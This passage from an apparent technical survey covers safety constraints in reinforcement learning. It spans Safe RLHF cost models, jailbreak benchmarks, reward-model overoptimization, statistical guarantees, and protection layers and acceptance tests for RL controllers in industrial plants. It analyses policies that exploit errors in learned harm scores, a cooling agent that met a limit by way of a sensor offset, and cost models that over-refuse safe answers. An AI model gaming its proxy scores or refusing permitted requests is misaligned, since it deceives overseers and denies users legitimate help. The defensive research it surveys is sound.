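| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% | 0 |
| Updated from predicted cost | 2.49 | 95% | 0.22 |
| Updated from measured cost | 2.05 | 95% | 0.54 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% | 1 |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% | 5 |

Using measured costs led to a higher multiplier, as the argument predicts, but the difference in final cost is about as large as the variation between runs. No rule for setting the multiplier met the cost limit. A fixed multiplier of 1 did best, reaching a lower cost than the adjusted multipliers, which were still rising too slowly. The world model's cost estimates were therefore good enough to support that lower cost. With the multiplier fixed at 5, the agents learned to avoid combat and lost every battle.

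Measured costs can't correct a world model that misses a danger completely. If the model predicts the same cost for a safe action and an unsafe one, raising the multiplier does not favour the safe action. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example in which the multiplier grows forever while the policy stays unsafe. A multiplier that keeps growing is also the warning sign of a constraint that is impossible to satisfy, but here the fault is in the model.

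### What each remedy has to measure

The remedies differ most in how often they need the truth.

| Remedy | True measurements it needs |
|---|---|
| Modifier adaptation | The plant's constraint values at every operating point, and estimates of their slopes |
| Trust-region filter | A run of the detailed model at every step, and later its slopes |
| Conformal band | None during the search; past measurements set aside for calibration |
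| MICE | The real cost of every step in new episodes |
| Pessimistic ensemble | None beyond the recorded episodes |
| Multiplier on measured cost | The total cost of each real episode |

The conformal band and the ensemble are the only options when nobody can measure the true constraint during the search. Without new measurements, however, neither can reveal that the optimizer has found an error in the learned constraint. If even a few new measurements are possible, they are more useful at the points the optimizer chose than at random ones. In the example of the 100 designs, measuring the chosen design once exposes the violation, while measuring random designs shows only that the model is right on average.

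Measuring many designs can bring the problem back if the measurements are noisy. Suppose the engineer measures each of the 16 feasible-looking designs in turn, with an error of standard deviation 0.05, and accepts the first that passes. A violator passes a single measurement only 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 16 does is 31%. Measuring the accepted design again, and rejecting it if it fails, reduces the chance of accepting a violator to less than 1%.

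## Using a cost model trained on human judgements

Most remedies for a learned constraint assume that someone can measure the true constraint, at least occasionally. For a language model's answers, the nearest thing to a measurement is a person's judgement of whether an answer is harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built a constraint from such judgements in *Safe RLHF*, which they believed was the first work to combine constrained RL with RLHF. Much of the later work on constrained language models extends their method or tries to repair it.

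### From labels to a limit

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers read a question with its answer and mark the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The workers then ranked different answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. These rankings can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful but less harmless than a refusal. Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately also made the workers agree with each other more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

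The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. For a pair in which people consider $y_w$ more harmful than $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. If two scores differ by 3, people should pick the higher-scoring answer as more harmful 95% of the time.

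The other two terms tie the scores to the labels by treating zero as the score of an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe. A score of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of a harmful label. Without these terms, adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a limit of zero would be meaningless.

Ideally, every answer to every question would score at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with RL, so they limited the average score instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of the cost and follows a running average of the scores. Its update,

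$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\text{average cost} - \text{threshold}),$$

keeps $\lambda$ positive but makes a small multiplier slow to react. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and an average cost 5 above the threshold, one update raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.22, but from 0.1 only to 0.102.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each round they sampled three to six answers per prompt from the current model, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran RL. From the second round on, they also red-teamed the latest model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and added the successful ones to the prompt set.

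Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating, a measure of how often people prefer one model to another, was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Differences of that size correspond to people preferring the final model about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively.

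The evidence for adjusting the multiplier is weaker, because GPT-4 did the judging. Dai and colleagues compared their method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the other's expense, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both objectives less than adjusting the multiplier did. Dai and colleagues also tried taking the cost from a plain safety classifier, and the resulting model was much less harmless than one trained with the full cost model.

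### The safe answers that the cost model rejected

Pandit and colleagues, whose fixed-penalty theorem appeared in the section on penalties, reached the opposite conclusion about classifiers. They object to the ranking term in the cost model's loss because five answers to one question give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels.

In their example, a very safe answer has a fixed score of −0.9. Another answer also has a safe label, but people always rank it as the more harmful of the two. With two comparisons for every label, its best score $C_2$ solves

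$$\sigma(C_2) = 2\,\sigma(-0.9 - C_2),$$

which gives about 0.1. The answer is over the limit of zero despite its label.

However, this example does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both labels for every pair. Ten comparisons therefore give twenty label terms, and each label counts once for every comparison its answer is in. The factor of 2 in the equation becomes 1, and the answer's best score becomes −0.45. The ranking terms still move safe answers' scores towards the limit, but they can't push a score across it if the labels and rankings are consistent and the network can score each answer separately. A developer who counted each label only once would have the problem that Pandit and colleagues describe.

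Their measurements are harder to dismiss. They trained a classifier on 2,500 prompts and answers labelled only as safe or unsafe, then used it and the Safe RLHF cost model to score 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model. The cost model judged 94 answers safe, and people agreed on 86 of them. The classifier judged 786 safe, and people agreed on 714. The cost model therefore rejected at least 628 safe answers, but it let through only 8 harmful ones, compared with the classifier's 72. For each, about 91% of the answers it judged safe were safe.

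Pandit and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to keywords. One user asked how to get information from government databases by social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The response was a refusal that described the practice as dangerous and unethical. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this refusal 0.70, where any score above zero counts as unsafe. The classifier scored it 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the limit of 0.5.

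XSTest, an external benchmark, tests for this fault with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues computed a score that gives a weight of 0.7 to correct answers to the harmless prompts and 0.3 to correct refusals of the harmful ones:

| Judge | Answers from Safe RLHF | Answers from Pandit and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 0.07 | 0.32 |
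| Pandit and colleagues' classifier | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The target in this test is the human score, so scoring above it is not an advantage. On the Safe RLHF answers, the classifier credited at least twelve responses that people did not.

Different training data could explain these gaps, so Pandit and colleagues also trained their classifier on Safe RLHF's own training set. On 1,000 held-out examples, the classifier correctly labeled 444 of the 466 safe answers and 526 of the 534 unsafe ones. The Safe RLHF cost model correctly labeled only 44 of the safe answers but all of the unsafe ones.

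That result gives the Safe RLHF cost model an accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues reported 96% for their first-round cost model and 86% for a version trained on data from all three rounds. The two teams may have used different versions or run the model differently. The scores may also still rank answers well but have shifted upwards, so that zero no longer separates safe answers from unsafe ones. In that case, a higher threshold would recover most of the safe answers it rejected, without retraining. Plotting the scores of the 466 safe and 534 unsafe answers would show whether such a threshold exists.

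### Who judged the safer model

Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the training method, replacing the multiplier with their fixed penalty. To separate the effects, they trained a model with each combination of cost model and training method. The table shows the share of safe answers on their own prompts and on JailbreakBench, an external set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training. People judged the answers to both sets of prompts, and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another team, also judged the JailbreakBench answers.

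| Cost model | Training method | Own prompts | JailbreakBench | JailbreakBench, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| Classifier | Multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Replacing the cost model helped more than replacing the training method, and replacing both gave a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. One possible reason is that the fixed penalty applies only while the average cost is over its limit. A cost model that rejects nearly everything could keep the penalty on permanently, which would make the objective an ordinary weighted sum.

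The paper also reports results from its own classifier, which classified 106 of the new model's 120 answers to new jailbreak prompts as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. But training had optimized the model against that same classifier, so these figures are weak evidence. Human judges saw a smaller difference. On 1,172 prompts, they considered the new model's answer less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties.

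The external evidence also has a weakness, because about 200 prompts in Pandit and colleagues' dataset imitate the design of JailbreakBench. The classifier's reported 98% accuracy comes from only 48 held-out examples.

The disagreement with Dai and colleagues about classifiers may come from the data and the starting model. Pandit and colleagues built their classifier on a chat model that already had safety training and chose many examples with misleading keywords. The results may also depend on the stage of training. Early on, when nearly all of a model's answers are harmful, rankings still show which are less harmful, while yes-or-no labels do not. Later, when most answers are close to the limit, the position of the limit matters more.

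### Other ways to combine harm with helpfulness

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) reviews the arrangements developers published before and alongside Safe RLHF, up to 2024. OpenAI's early instruction-following models used a single reward model and left the people ranking the answers to weigh helpfulness against safety, which made their task ambiguous. Anthropic trained one reward model on separate helpfulness and safety data, and the balance then depended on the training settings. DeepMind and OpenAI later combined the outputs of separate models directly, while Meta used its safety model as a constraint in Llama 2.

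More recent research mostly keeps the constraint and changes how it is enforced. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each safety requirement its own multiplier and puts fixed weights on the preferences, much as a plant controller separates hard limits from soft ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer. It also describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of RL. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

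These methods still depend on the quality of the harm score. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its harm scores from the unified cost model that Dai and colleagues released, which ranked only 70% of test pairs correctly. A better optimizer can't correct such errors and may exploit them more thoroughly.

### When a better score means a worse answer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured how policies exploit errors in reward models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its labels and optimized policies against those models.

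*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true quality rises for a time and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data reduce this over-optimization but do not remove it. RLHF normally includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model's answers, but according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), that penalty alone has not prevented the problem.

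Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to stop increasing rewards at the point where output quality starts to fall. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic text measures in place of human judgement. When they maximized either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the peak the "proxy point".

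Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Because these are equality constraints, a multiplier can become negative and push a reward back down. The method scored higher than ordinary PPO with a fixed weighting when both had ten preliminary runs to choose their settings. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The two rewards were correlated, so the best thresholds for the pair differed from those for each reward alone.

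The same idea could apply to a cost model. Once answers are safe enough, lowering their cost scores further may make them less helpful without reducing real harm. Pandit and colleagues observed something similar with a penalty weight of 30, when their classifier rated every answer safe but many answers received low helpfulness scores.

However, finding a proxy point requires measuring the true objective, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. Their version that searches for the thresholds during a single training run also has to query the true objective repeatedly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied their method to a learned reward model and used a gold model to locate the turning point. For a real product, developers would have to interrupt training and collect new human ratings.

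### A statistical test on the average score

Chittepu and colleagues add two safeguards to Safe RLHF. During training they replace the limit on the average cost with

$$\text{mean} + K \times \text{standard deviation} \;\le\; \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $K$ allows for sampling error. This is a back-off that shrinks with larger batches and test sets. After training, they generate answers to prompts held out for the purpose, score them with the cost model and compute an upper confidence bound on the average. If the bound is above $\tau$, the algorithm returns no model, and the developer can fall back on the earlier one.

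Suppose the scores average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5, and the threshold is 0. At 90% confidence, the upper bound is slightly above zero with 1,000 test prompts, so the model fails. With 4,000 prompts and the same average, the bound is −0.10 and the model passes.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. The permitted failure rate was 10%. If the true rate were exactly that, 30 independent trials would all succeed 4% of the time, so the result only just supports the claim that the method stays within the permitted rate. The trials also resampled the same data. In a separate test with one run per threshold, the method met all five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 rated the method's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29.

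The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, which may differ from the harm that people would see, however many prompts the test uses.

The cost model's zero point can also be arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the label terms from the model's loss and trained only on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change this loss, so the data do not determine which answers fall below zero. A guarantee that the average score is below zero therefore does not by itself mean that the answers are safe.

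### How a harm limit differs from a plant limit

An engineer can check a suspect thermometer against a better one, but there is no such instrument for harm, and the people who label it disagree. If two equally accurate raters agree on two thirds of yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, each is right about 79% of the time, and a majority of five such raters is right about 93% of the time. Having several people label each example therefore reduces random error.

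Recalibrating the cost model or adding a margin does not settle what should count as harmful. Pandit and colleagues labelled an answer unsafe if it could help someone break the law, whatever the user's purpose. One answer they labelled unsafe told a novelist how citizens of a dystopia might smuggle information past surveillance. Another developer might accept that answer, so each developer has to decide on a rule and write it into the instructions for raters.

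A cost of −3 has a meaning only for one cost model, unlike a threshold of 200 °C, which means the same in any reactor. Under the loss of Dai and colleagues, a cost of −3 should correspond to about a 5% chance of a harmful label. A developer can check this by collecting labels for new answers and calculating the harmful share among those that score near −3. If the share is 20%, the developer can lower the threshold until the share is acceptable. Without this calibration, a margin in cost units has no clear size. Recalibrating takes little work because it leaves the cost model unchanged, but it can't fix scores whose zero point varies from prompt to prompt. Fixing those requires new training with absolute labels.

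Training also changes the answers that the cost model has to score. This can make the cost model less accurate, whereas a reactor's thermometer doesn't lose accuracy because the optimizer has found a new operating point. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes over-optimization to this shift and to uncertainty in the learned score. In Dai and colleagues' second round, which introduced answers from a retrained model and the first red-team prompts, the cost model's accuracy on safety labels fell from 95.6% to 84.5%. Its ranking accuracy hardly changed, going from 74% to 76%. They had retrained the cost model on the new data, so the drop probably means that safe and unsafe answers had become harder to tell apart.

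The most direct way to correct the cost model is to collect new labels on the current model's answers. Safe RLHF does this in repeated rounds, and the new labels serve the same purpose as plant measurements in modifier adaptation. Recalibration may be enough if the cost model still ranks answers well. A safety margin based on the cost model's errors on old answers can be too small for new ones.

Some users search for prompts that make a model give unsafe answers, whereas disturbances in an industrial plant are not chosen to exploit the controller's weak points. On JailbreakBench, the Safe RLHF model gave unsafe answers to 86 of 200 prompts, and Pandit and colleagues' model to 17. At those rates, if failures are independent, someone who tries ten prompts would get at least one unsafe answer 99.6% of the time from the Safe RLHF model and 59% of the time from the other. Chittepu and colleagues'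 statistical guarantee does not cover users who search for weak points, because it assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test.

Red-teaming and relabelling help against known attacks. Recalibrating on ordinary prompts does not help, because few of those prompts are attacks, and a margin on the average cost has the same weakness. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adversarial prompts, held-out human judgements and calibration checks as separate tests of the final model, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

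The remaining difference is that the safety constraint applies to an average. Engineers apply a temperature limit to every batch, but what *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the "expected safety constraint" allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. Suppose 90% of answers score −4 and 10% score 6. The average is −3, which meets the threshold of Dai and colleagues' later rounds, although the cost model classifies one answer in ten as harmful. With 4,000 test prompts, Chittepu and colleagues' upper bound on the average would be −2.94, so the language model would easily pass their test at a threshold of 0.

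Better labels and recalibrated scores would not change this arithmetic, and adding a margin might not help much either. If the developer lowered the threshold to −4, the model could meet it by moving the safe answers' scores from −4 to −5.1 and leaving the harmful answers unchanged.

The constraint has to measure something else, such as the share of answers over the limit or the average excess per answer. A classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 partly solves the problem, because even a perfectly safe answer can offset only a little harm. Pandit and colleagues still limit the average of those scores, and argue that a limit on every possible answer would make training brittle. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. RAD could therefore detect the harmful tenth in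 this example, if the cost model scores those answers correctly.

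## Testing the result and adding protection outside the optimizer

Models are imperfect and sensors fail, so engineers expect the optimizer to be wrong sometimes, however well they choose limits, penalties and back-offs. They therefore rely on other equipment, most of it much simpler than the optimizer, to keep a bad setpoint from causing an accident.

### The layers around a reactor

Suppose a faulty flow reading leads the optimizer to a setpoint at which the pressure in a reactor keeps rising. A slide from Honeywell (2017) shows the order in which a plant's layers of protection respond:

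1. The basic process control system, made up of the plant's ordinary controllers, tries to hold the pressure near its target.
2. At the alarm level, an operator gets a warning and can cut the feed by hand.
3. At the trip level, the safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts the unit down. An SIS is a set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state.
4. If the pressure still rises, a mechanical device acts. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure lifts it off its seat, so it needs neither software nor electricity.

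The process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems (SISs) is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The typical layers of protection in IEC (2003) extend beyond the relief valve to evacuation procedures and emergency broadcasts for the surrounding community. An SIS doesn't trade off profit against risk. After shutting a unit down, it normally has to keep the unit shut down until someone resets it. Operators also normally need a way to trigger the shutdown without going through the SIS's logic, such as an emergency stop button.

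IEC assigns each safety function, such as closing the feed valve at a set pressure, a safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that act only when something goes wrong, the level depends on how often they may fail when the plant needs them:

| Level | Average probability of failure per demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
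| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Ordinary control systems get much less credit. Unless engineers build one to the standard, they must assume that it reduces risk by a factor of less than 10 and that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. An RL policy that chooses setpoints or valve positions belongs to this control layer, so under these rules it would get little credit for safety, whatever its record in simulation.

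### What a shared cause does to two layers

Suppose the pressure reaches the trip level once in ten years, and the SIS fails on one demand in 100. The SIS then fails to stop the pressure rise about once in 1,000 years. If the relief valve also fails once in 100 demands, the two fail together once in 10,000 demands, or once in 100,000 years, but only if their failures are independent.

A shared cause can disable both layers. IEC's example is plugging, which could block the relief valves and the sensors of the SIS alike. Reliability engineers describe such causes with a beta factor, $\beta$, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each layer fails with probability $p$, then

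$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 .$$

With $p = 0.01$, this gives:

| Failures from a shared cause | Both layers fail | Risk reduction from the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 demands | 100 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 17 |
| 12% | 1 in 780 | 8 |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 5 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 |

When $\beta$ is 12%, the reactor's pressure gets past both layers once in about 7,800 years instead of once in 100,000. A better relief valve would hardly help, because even if it never failed on its own, the shared cause would still disable both layers once in about 830 demands. A second layer therefore can't reduce risk by more than a factor of $1/\beta$.

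*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimates $\beta$ from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. It suggests values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook, so earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. These values are for components of the same type, such as two shutdown valves. An electronic trip and a spring-loaded valve probably share fewer causes of failure, which is a good reason to use both.

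IEC requires designers to check that shared failures are rare enough to meet the overall safety target, and to consider how diverse and physically separate the layers are. Edition 2.1 of the standard keeps a requirement on common causes. If one thermometer serves both the controller and the trip, and it sticks at a low reading, the controller overheats the reactor and the trip never acts. The 2003 edition allows control and protection to share a device like this only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

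### Shields, filters and fallback controllers

In RL, a safety filter, also called a shield, checks each action before it reaches the equipment. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that the filter changes an action only if it expects a violation. One version removes the unsafe action from the list of options and has the policy choose again. Another, action projection, replaces the proposed action $a_\pi$ with the closest one that a model of the dynamics, $F$, predicts to be safe:

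$$\min_a \lVert a - a_\pi \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g\big(F(s,a)\big) \le 0 .$$

A control barrier function makes the filter act earlier. Despite its name, it adds no term to the objective. If $h(s)$ is the distance to the limit, the filter requires

$$h\big(F(s,a)\big) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1,$$

so that one step can use at most a share $\kappa$ of the remaining room. With ten degrees of room and $\kappa = 0.3$, the next action may heat the reactor by at most three degrees.

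Looking one step ahead isn't always enough. Suppose a reactor is at 190 °C with a limit of 200 °C, and full cooling can slow the temperature's rise by only 1 degree per minute each minute. If the reactor is heating at 4 degrees per minute, it will gain another 8 degrees before the temperature stops rising. At 5 degrees per minute it will gain 12.5, so it will exceed the limit whatever the filter does. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter avoids this by planning ahead, as MPC does. It allows an action only if a safe backup plan would still exist afterwards, and otherwise carries out the backup plan it already has.

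A filter can also make the policy behind it worse. Suppose the limit is 2 and the filter lowers every higher proposal to 2. A policy that proposes 3 then earns the same reward as one that proposes 2, so training doesn't favor the safe proposal. The policy may come to depend on the filter at every step, so that every filter failure becomes a violation. A small penalty for each correction avoids this. Developers should also record how often the filter intervenes, because the violation rate is roughly the intervention rate multiplied by the filter's failure rate.

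*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) gives some evidence for correcting actions directly. In one cooling study it reviews, a policy that imitated an existing controller and then had its actions corrected caused far fewer thermal violations than one trained with penalties in its reward. The review also says that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

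### Reinforcement learning on real equipment

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane used an RL agent to run the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. For three months at each site, the agent and the existing rule-based controller took turns, usually on alternate days. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, the agent used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller on the campus and 13% less in the commercial building.

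Every five minutes, the agent generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 limits on its actions. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measurements that also had limits, such as water temperatures. The agent discarded any combination whose average prediction plus one standard deviation broke a limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy score, but 5% of the time it tried a promising one with uncertain predictions.

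The agent could guarantee the limits on its actions but not the limits on measurements. It met the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. The rule-based controller took over if the agent exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action, or if anyone involved was uneasy about its choices. An operator then had to flip a switch before the agent could resume. The building's management system also ran its own safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

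*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. The chemical company ENEOS Materials has used reinforcement learning for much longer, on a distillation column in Japan where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier, Yokogawa, reports a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. Engineers trained the policy in a simulator, and for six months operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The policy then controlled the column directly for 35 days, with no manual takeovers and no off-specification product.

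Yokogawa (2023) reported that the policy used 40% less steam than manual control and coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. The policy has now run for more than four years. Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit the policy's actions, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks.

Yokogawa (2025) has since installed several RL agents to control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator and connected them to the control system so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied. Its announcements do not include the number of alarms or trips, so they are weaker evidence that the agents are safe than that they reduce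 resource use.

### When the policy and its filter learn from the same data

In the cooling experiments, the networks that predicted energy use and the networks that checked the limits shared an architecture and a dataset. The rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings, so early versions of both often made predictions from the building's current state alone, without using the settings. Such a network had a low average error on past data, but it couldn't distinguish an efficient action from a wasteful one, or a safe action from an unsafe one.

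Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. All ten networks could have this fault, so independent protection came from the rule-based controller, the management system's checks and the operators, none of which had learned from the same data as the networks.

Optimization makes a shared fault matter more. Suppose a language model gives 100,000 answers, of which 10,000 are harmful, and its cost model misses 500 of those. Training against the cost model removes the 9,500 that it catches and leaves the 500 that it misses. Now add a filter that also misses 5% of the harmful answers from the original model:

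| Relation between filter and cost model | Harmful answers the filter misses before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 500 of 10,000 | 25 of 500 |
| Filter misses half of what the cost model misses | 500 of 10,000 | 250 of 500 |
| Identical errors | 500 of 10,000 | 500 of 500 |

The three filters would score equally if tested on the original model's answers. After training, one lets through twenty times as many harmful answers as another. Training against one of the two models therefore raises the share of failures that have a common cause, so that share is not a fixed property of the pair.

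Developers can measure how much the filter's errors overlap with the cost model's by having people find harmful answers that the cost model passed and counting how many the filter also passes. If the filter misses 5% of these, the same rate as for other harmful answers, its errors look independent of the cost model's. If it misses half, it only halves the remaining harm. Using different labellers, instructions and base models should reduce the overlap, but separate training runs alone don't guarantee that.

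Rules and physical limits avoid this problem when they can express the requirement. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine government agencies advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, citing concerns about reliability, including false but plausible output. Developers can rarely write a language model's harm limit as a rule or enforce it with a device such as a relief valve, so they have to depend more on diverse judges and on testing.

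### An acceptance test for a finished policy

1. Freeze the policy, its filter and its settings. Decide on the number of trials and the pass mark before the first trial.
2. Measure violations with an instrument or judge that had no part in training. The cooling agent shows why. Its water had to stay at or below 45 °F on the main supply sensor, which read 2 degrees lower than the chillers' own sensors. The agent learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, so that the main sensor read 45. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor is right. If that sensor reads 2 degrees low, the water is too warm and the records show no violation.
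3. Report the share of episodes with a violation, the size and duration of the worst one, and the average excess. Report the filter's interventions separately. In a simulator, also run the policy without the filter.
4. Create the disturbances that matter instead of waiting for them. Stop a cooling pump, bias a sensor, delay a valve and move the feed outside its training range. For a language model, include prompts from people who are trying to get around its training.
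5. Test each protective layer by creating the condition that should trigger it, and test the layers together to look for shared failures.

CISA recommends starting on test equipment, moving to more realistic systems that are not in production, and only then testing in production.

The number of trials determines how much a clean result proves. If the true violation rate is $p$, then $n$ independent trials contain no violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

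$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes 3,000 trials without a violation, its violation rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, because a policy with a higher rate would do so less than 5% of the time. The same bound requires about 4,740 trials if one violation occurs and about 6,300 if two occur. As with the bioreactor's 500 batches, the test also rejects many acceptable policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.03% has only a 41% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a violation.

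The trials have to be independent. If 50 batches of 60 steps contain no violation, they should be counted as 50 trials rather than 3,000, because the steps within a batch share the same feed and equipment. This gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 5.8% on the probability of a violation per batch.

For equipment that runs continuously, dividing the running time without problems by three gives a similar bound on the average time between problems, if they occur at a constant rate. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, with cooling energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violations.

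| Running time without a reported problem | What it shows at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| ENEOS, first 35 days | Less than one problem every 12 days |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2,000 hours | Less than one every 28 days |
| ENEOS, four years | Less than one every 16 months |
| 34 years | Less than one every 100,000 hours |

The last row gives the lowest failure rate that IEC lets engineers assume for an ordinary control system, and no RL controller has run long enough to demonstrate a rate that low.

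Independent layers make testing more practical. Showing directly that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, while showing that each of two layers fails less than once in 100 takes about 300 such trials per layer. Multiplying the two results gives 1 in 10,000 only if the layers fail independently, which testing them separately can't establish.

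### Why the bound lapses

The bound of 0.1% applies to one policy facing one distribution of conditions. Retraining produces a different policy, which the old trials did not test. The cooling agent made 288 decisions a day and used new networks each day, so 3,000 decisions would have covered more than ten versions. A developer can run a fixed set of tests on each version before it takes control. Luo and colleagues did this by checking the predicted effects of each setting, although those checks don't measure a violation rate.

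Changed inputs have the same effect on a frozen policy. Suppose a reactor policy breaks its limit in 0.01% of normal batches but in 10% of batches with unusually hot feed. If the test contained no hot feed, the policy would probably pass. If a new supplier then makes 5% of the feed hot, the violation rate rises to about 0.5%, five times the 0.1% bound. Reporting results by condition exposes such gaps. If 100 of the 3,000 test batches had hot feed and none broke the limit, the test would support a bound of only about 3% for hot feed.

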